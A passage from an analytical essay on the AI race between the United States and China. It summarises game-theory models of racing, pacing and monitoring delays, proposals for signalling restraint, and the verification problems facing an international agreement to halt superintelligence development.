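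Mueller also notes that China may not want to stop American AI. It could let American companies do the expensive work, copy what they learn and try to make better use of it. Chinese models are only months behind, so this plan is realistic unless the gap suddenly widens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes it as hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over work that appears harmless.

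Covert sabotage is more plausible than war, because governments already carry out cyberattacks on each other and can deny them. But it is also the form of attack least likely to deter anyone. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and a threat that nobody recognises doesn't change a rival's plans, as the US Army's Task Force Smith found in Korea in 1950.

### Restraint and resilience

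Several proposals from 2026 accept the danger that MAIM describes and try to make attacks less tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to trample them. The reassurance only has to be convincing enough that rivals see war as worse than waiting. Delaney is sceptical of such promises because a state that became dominant could break them with little fear of punishment.

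In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose protecting American AI projects well enough to survive an attack, and preparing defences against a rival's new AI weapons. Mazarr proposes something similar, but would also have states formally promise not to attack each other's AI work. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over many steps, so there would be no single moment when a state had to strike or submit.

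These plans depend less on knowing a rival's strength. If each side can survive a surprise, it can wait for better evidence before acting. But the plans don't slow AI down, and Frelinger and Mueller say theirs isn't meant to. A defender that wants more time for safety work would gain little from them unless its rival also agreed to wait. Mazarr also assumes that AI will advance gradually. If automated research brought a sudden jump, a state that had planned to ride it out could be left watching the last stage of a rival's programme with no way to interrupt it.

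## Mutual slowing when neither side can see the other clearly

A country that can't safely sabotage a rival's AI programme may still be able to agree with the rival that both will slow down. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard.

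Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race, and each gets these payoffs:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

Both developers do best if both slow down. But a developer that slows alone gets nothing, so each should race unless it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to slow. If the payoff from racing alone were 12 instead of 8, each would race whatever it expected the other to do, and only a penalty could change that. Fudenberg and Koh find that the table applies when the risk of disaster is high relative to the profits from going further, and the version with 12 applies when the risk is low. Growing danger can therefore give developers a reason to cooperate, but they still have to trust each other.

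A developer may not know how strong its rival is or whether that rival is really slowing down. The models suggest that hiding strength can make a race safer, but hiding conduct usually makes it more dangerous.

### Hidden strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If it works, the more hostile the teams are to each other, the less the losers get.

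With two fully hostile teams and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both. With full information, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were any more cautious, the other team could gain by cutting corners to overtake it. A leader that is 1 or more ahead can be completely safe. Close races are therefore more dangerous, and teams with full information know when they are in one.

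Public information can be safer than private, however, when teams are less hostile and capability counts for little. With half the hostility and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if every team knows all teams' capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%, but it is no longer realistic. In 2013 researchers could plausibly say they had no idea how close they were to powerful AI. Developers now test their models constantly, so the useful comparison is between private and public information, where the difference in risk is smaller and either can be safer.

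Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the higher score always wins and add a measure of how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 might give a state a 55% chance of winning an indecisive race and a 99% chance of winning a very decisive one. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive.

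States cut back on safety when they learn that they are nearly level with a rival, but compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In an indecisive race, the calming effect of discovering a wide gap is larger on average than the opposite effect of discovering a narrow one.

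Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, and indecisive when researchers have to search widely for something that works. AI has elements of both, since training a larger version of a known model is fairly predictable, while a new training method may come from a weaker laboratory. Publishing test results that show American and Chinese developers are evenly matched would be most dangerous if both thought one more training run would decide the race.

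In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues apply similar ideas to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The result depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If the states are level and the winner takes everything, one of their settings gives these results:

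- **Less than 1.6 times as bad:** both states race.
- **Between 1.6 and 8.9 times:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **More than 8.9 times:** each state pauses whatever the other does.

This changes when one state is clearly ahead. If one state would win 95% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses whether its rival pauses or races. The weaker state sees a chance to overtake, so it races unless the catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

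In this model, both states know the size of the gap between them. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a moratorium would be stable in more cases if the states didn't know this, and their formulas support the conjecture in at least one case. If each state knows that one of them has the large lead, but thinks it equally likely to be the leader or the laggard, both pause when the catastrophe is at least about a quarter as bad as a safe win is good, whatever each expects the other to do.

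However, governments rarely think they are equally likely to be ahead or behind. If both states wrongly believe they are far behind, each will race even against a paused rival unless the catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad. American politicians made this mistake about Soviet missiles. Secrecy about strength therefore helps only if it leaves each side thinking it is as likely to be ahead as behind, but military planners who can't see a rival's strength tend to assume the worst.

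### Hidden conduct

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. Each step raises a firm's own profits but might cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that treats its rival's technology as fixed should stop when the percentage gain in profits from the next step no longer exceeds the chance that the step causes a disaster. If development raises profits at a rate of 50% a year, and the risk starts at 10% a year and doubles annually, the firm should stop after about 2.3 years, when the two rates are equal.

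If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and also prefer to stop.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives at random, at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. At a rate of four a year, that is three months. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, while its rival's work still risks disaster. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race forever, which makes a disaster certain.

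With faster news, both firms stop eventually, but each would rather stop second. A firm's gain from holding out is roughly proportional to the delay, because its rival will stop soon after hearing the news. But every extra month that both continue leaves both worse off. The firms therefore go past the stopping point, on average, by at most an amount of order 1/ω. Once monitoring is fast, halving the delay roughly halves this limit.

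All of this assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival may be a type that never stops. The result then depends on how much they trust each other:

- **Low trust:** both firms always race, because a firm that stops will probably get nothing in return.
- **Medium trust:** rational firms may stop together at once, or race for ever. Neither is willing to stop first.
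- **High trust:** stopping first can be worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever falls quickly as trust increases.

Faster detection can at first make matters worse. Two firms that plan to stop on the same day are each tempted to continue until they confirm that the other has stopped. The sooner confirmation would arrive, the less each firm loses by waiting for it, and if both wait, neither stops. But faster detection also makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

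In one of the paper's illustrations, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the unit of time is a year, the firms can stop together when news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive. They always race when it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile when it takes less than seven months. Trust as low as 8% can be enough because disaster is extremely likely in this example, so the figures shouldn't be applied to actual monitoring. More generally, a modest improvement in monitoring may not help unless someone is also prepared to stop first.

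Tan is less hopeful that danger will make anyone wait because, in that model, a developer that holds back doesn't persuade its rival to do the same. Sharing the prize with the loser would help by making it less important to be first. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether slowing down can influence a rival, which depends on whether the rival can see the slowdown.

### Pacing and unreleased models

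In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets firms change speed at any time. In that paper, safety work advances at a steady rate, slower than development at full speed. A disaster is possible only when the most advanced technology exceeds what safety work can handle.

Racing means always developing at full speed. Pacing means catching up with the safety line and then advancing with it, and the leader usually waits for a firm that is behind. When the danger beyond the line is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are equilibria, and two firms that would prefer to pace may still race because each expects the other to.

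This changes if rivals see each new model only after a fixed lag, because a firm keeps the lead it has secretly built even after its rival finds out and starts racing. For an example, take safety work at half of full speed, a discount rate of 50% a year and a constant danger beyond the line. A year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's own profits by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 45%. The longest lag at which pacing can survive is then:

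| Yearly chance of disaster beyond the safety line | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 18% | Pacing is impossible |
| 22% | 7 months |
| 26% | 14 months |
| 33% | 35 months |
| 39% or more | Any lag |

Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so the table shows only when pacing is possible. A firm that thinks the danger is 22% has a reason to cheat at a lag it would accept if it thought the danger was 33%. Disagreement about the risk can therefore ruin an agreement even if both firms are honest about their models.

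Faster safety work also helps, because firms then give up less by pacing. If safety work moved at 90% of full speed in this example and the lag was short, pacing would become possible at a yearly risk of about 4% instead of 18%.

By late October 2026, about three months had passed since the oldest of the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned about finished training. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, as METR has done, could shorten the lag before outsiders learn of such models. An evaluator could tell rivals that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing its models' scores. That would reveal the developer's conduct while keeping much of its strength private, the combination that works best in the theoretical models. Some information would still leak, because a rival that knows the pace and the starting point can estimate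 the developer's current strength. The evaluator would also have to know about every large project, and METR sees only what a company shows it.

### Proposals and talks in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees, had 1,386 signatories by mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. It calls for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, not for an immediate slowdown. Developing the tools first is sensible, because a government that promised to slow down before it could check on its rivals would be relying entirely on trust.

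In September, Amodei argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that critics thought government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. The critics have a point, because a speed limit would make it harder for newcomers to overtake the leaders. But those companies could also want pacing for a selfish reason, because a disaster would end their profits too.

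After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't explain what they would be, while China's account stressed human control of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this.

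By early December neither government had announced a limit on training or a way to check one. The incident channel could still be useful, because a quick explanation may prevent mistaken retaliation when an accident or a cyberattack looks like a rival's sabotage.

### Signals of restraint

A leading state can also make a race less tempting by reducing what its rivals expect to lose, for example by promising restraint, as *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a convincing promise would lower hostility. With two teams, full information and a maximum capability of 2, halving hostility cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

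The promise is hard to make convincing because an aggressive state would make it too. Suppose a peaceful state gains 20 by avoiding a preventive war, and an aggressive state gains that 20 plus 100 from dominating its rivals later. The peaceful state could spend up to 20 to prove its good intentions, for example on a disarmament programme. But the aggressive state would willingly spend that much as well, so the spending would not show which kind of state it was.

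A loss works better if the state suffers it only when it breaks its promise. A public commitment puts only the state's reputation at risk, so *Demonstrating Restraint* also considers escrow, in which the state would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its word. In the example, the assets would have to be worth more than 100 to the state. If powerful AI later made the country enormously rich, even a very large deposit might look small. The country's leaders may also have changed by then.

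The United States could instead try to make domination impossible by building AI that refuses to help with it. But refusals are unreliable, and a rival would have to verify both that the known models have these limits and that there are no secret models. Ruling out secret models is much harder, because inspecting known data centres can't show that there are no others.

*Demonstrating Restraint* offers more hope for combining several weak signals, because real rivals would also doubt that the United States will ever get such power. But these signals are less useful for slowing AI development than for preventing an attack, because a state can promise to use a lead kindly and still race to get it.

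### What inspectors would have to see

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn where the weapons are and how to destroy them. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let each country photograph the other from the air. The flights would have revealed targets and how far behind the Soviet Union was.

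An AI agreement would raise the same problem. A list of a country's data centres would help inspectors, but it would also help anyone planning to sabotage them. Inspectors who examined the training code could take home methods that their own country's developers lack.

The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft sets these limits on training:

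- **Above 10²⁴ computing operations:** prohibited.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** unrestricted.

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Governments would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would check whether the monitored chips were training new models or running existing ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking,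 which would reveal less to inspectors.

Finding the chips would be very hard, since Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents. A country that hid even a small part of that much computing power could break the training limit. But inspectors wouldn't have to find every chip, as long as they usually found secret projects before the projects could overtake everyone else.

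Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate of improvement, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than seven months after two years of better methods.

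The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable. Its supporters expect this to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe is most severe here, because an inspector has to understand a researcher's new idea to judge whether it breaks the rules, but can confirm that a chip is running an old model without learning much about a company's methods.

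Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that a government could abuse. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. Someone who puts the risk much lower, or expects safety research to succeed within a few years, would have little reason to accept a halt lasting decades. The draft also provides for a gradual start with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would require much less agreement about the danger.

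### Can anyone count and cap AI like weapons?

Sceptics argue that arms control is a poor model for AI. A missile has one purpose, and a satellite can photograph its silo, whereas the same chips can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. A state can destroy the missiles it gives up, but a developer can keep a copy of a model on a few disks. Private companies also do most AI development, and under a slowdown they would lose ordinary products as well as military ones.

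A limit on training also does nothing about models that already exist. The draft's supporters wanted the halt to begin before anyone had built AI that could do much of AI research. They warned that inspectors would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. METR's October 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled suggests that controls on running models may already be necessary.

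But nuclear weapons were hard to count too. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers rather than the warheads inside the missiles, because satellites could see the launchers. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. A limit on chips could fail in the same way, as developers learn to do more with each chip.

SALT I nevertheless gave both sides a better idea of what the other was building, and they negotiated further limits later. An AI agreement could start similarly, with each country reporting its largest training runs in advance and letting inspectors check the chips where those runs take place. This would miss small secret projects and clever new methods, but it would at least show whether the biggest known projects were slowing down. Either country could resume at full speed if the other stopped cooperating.
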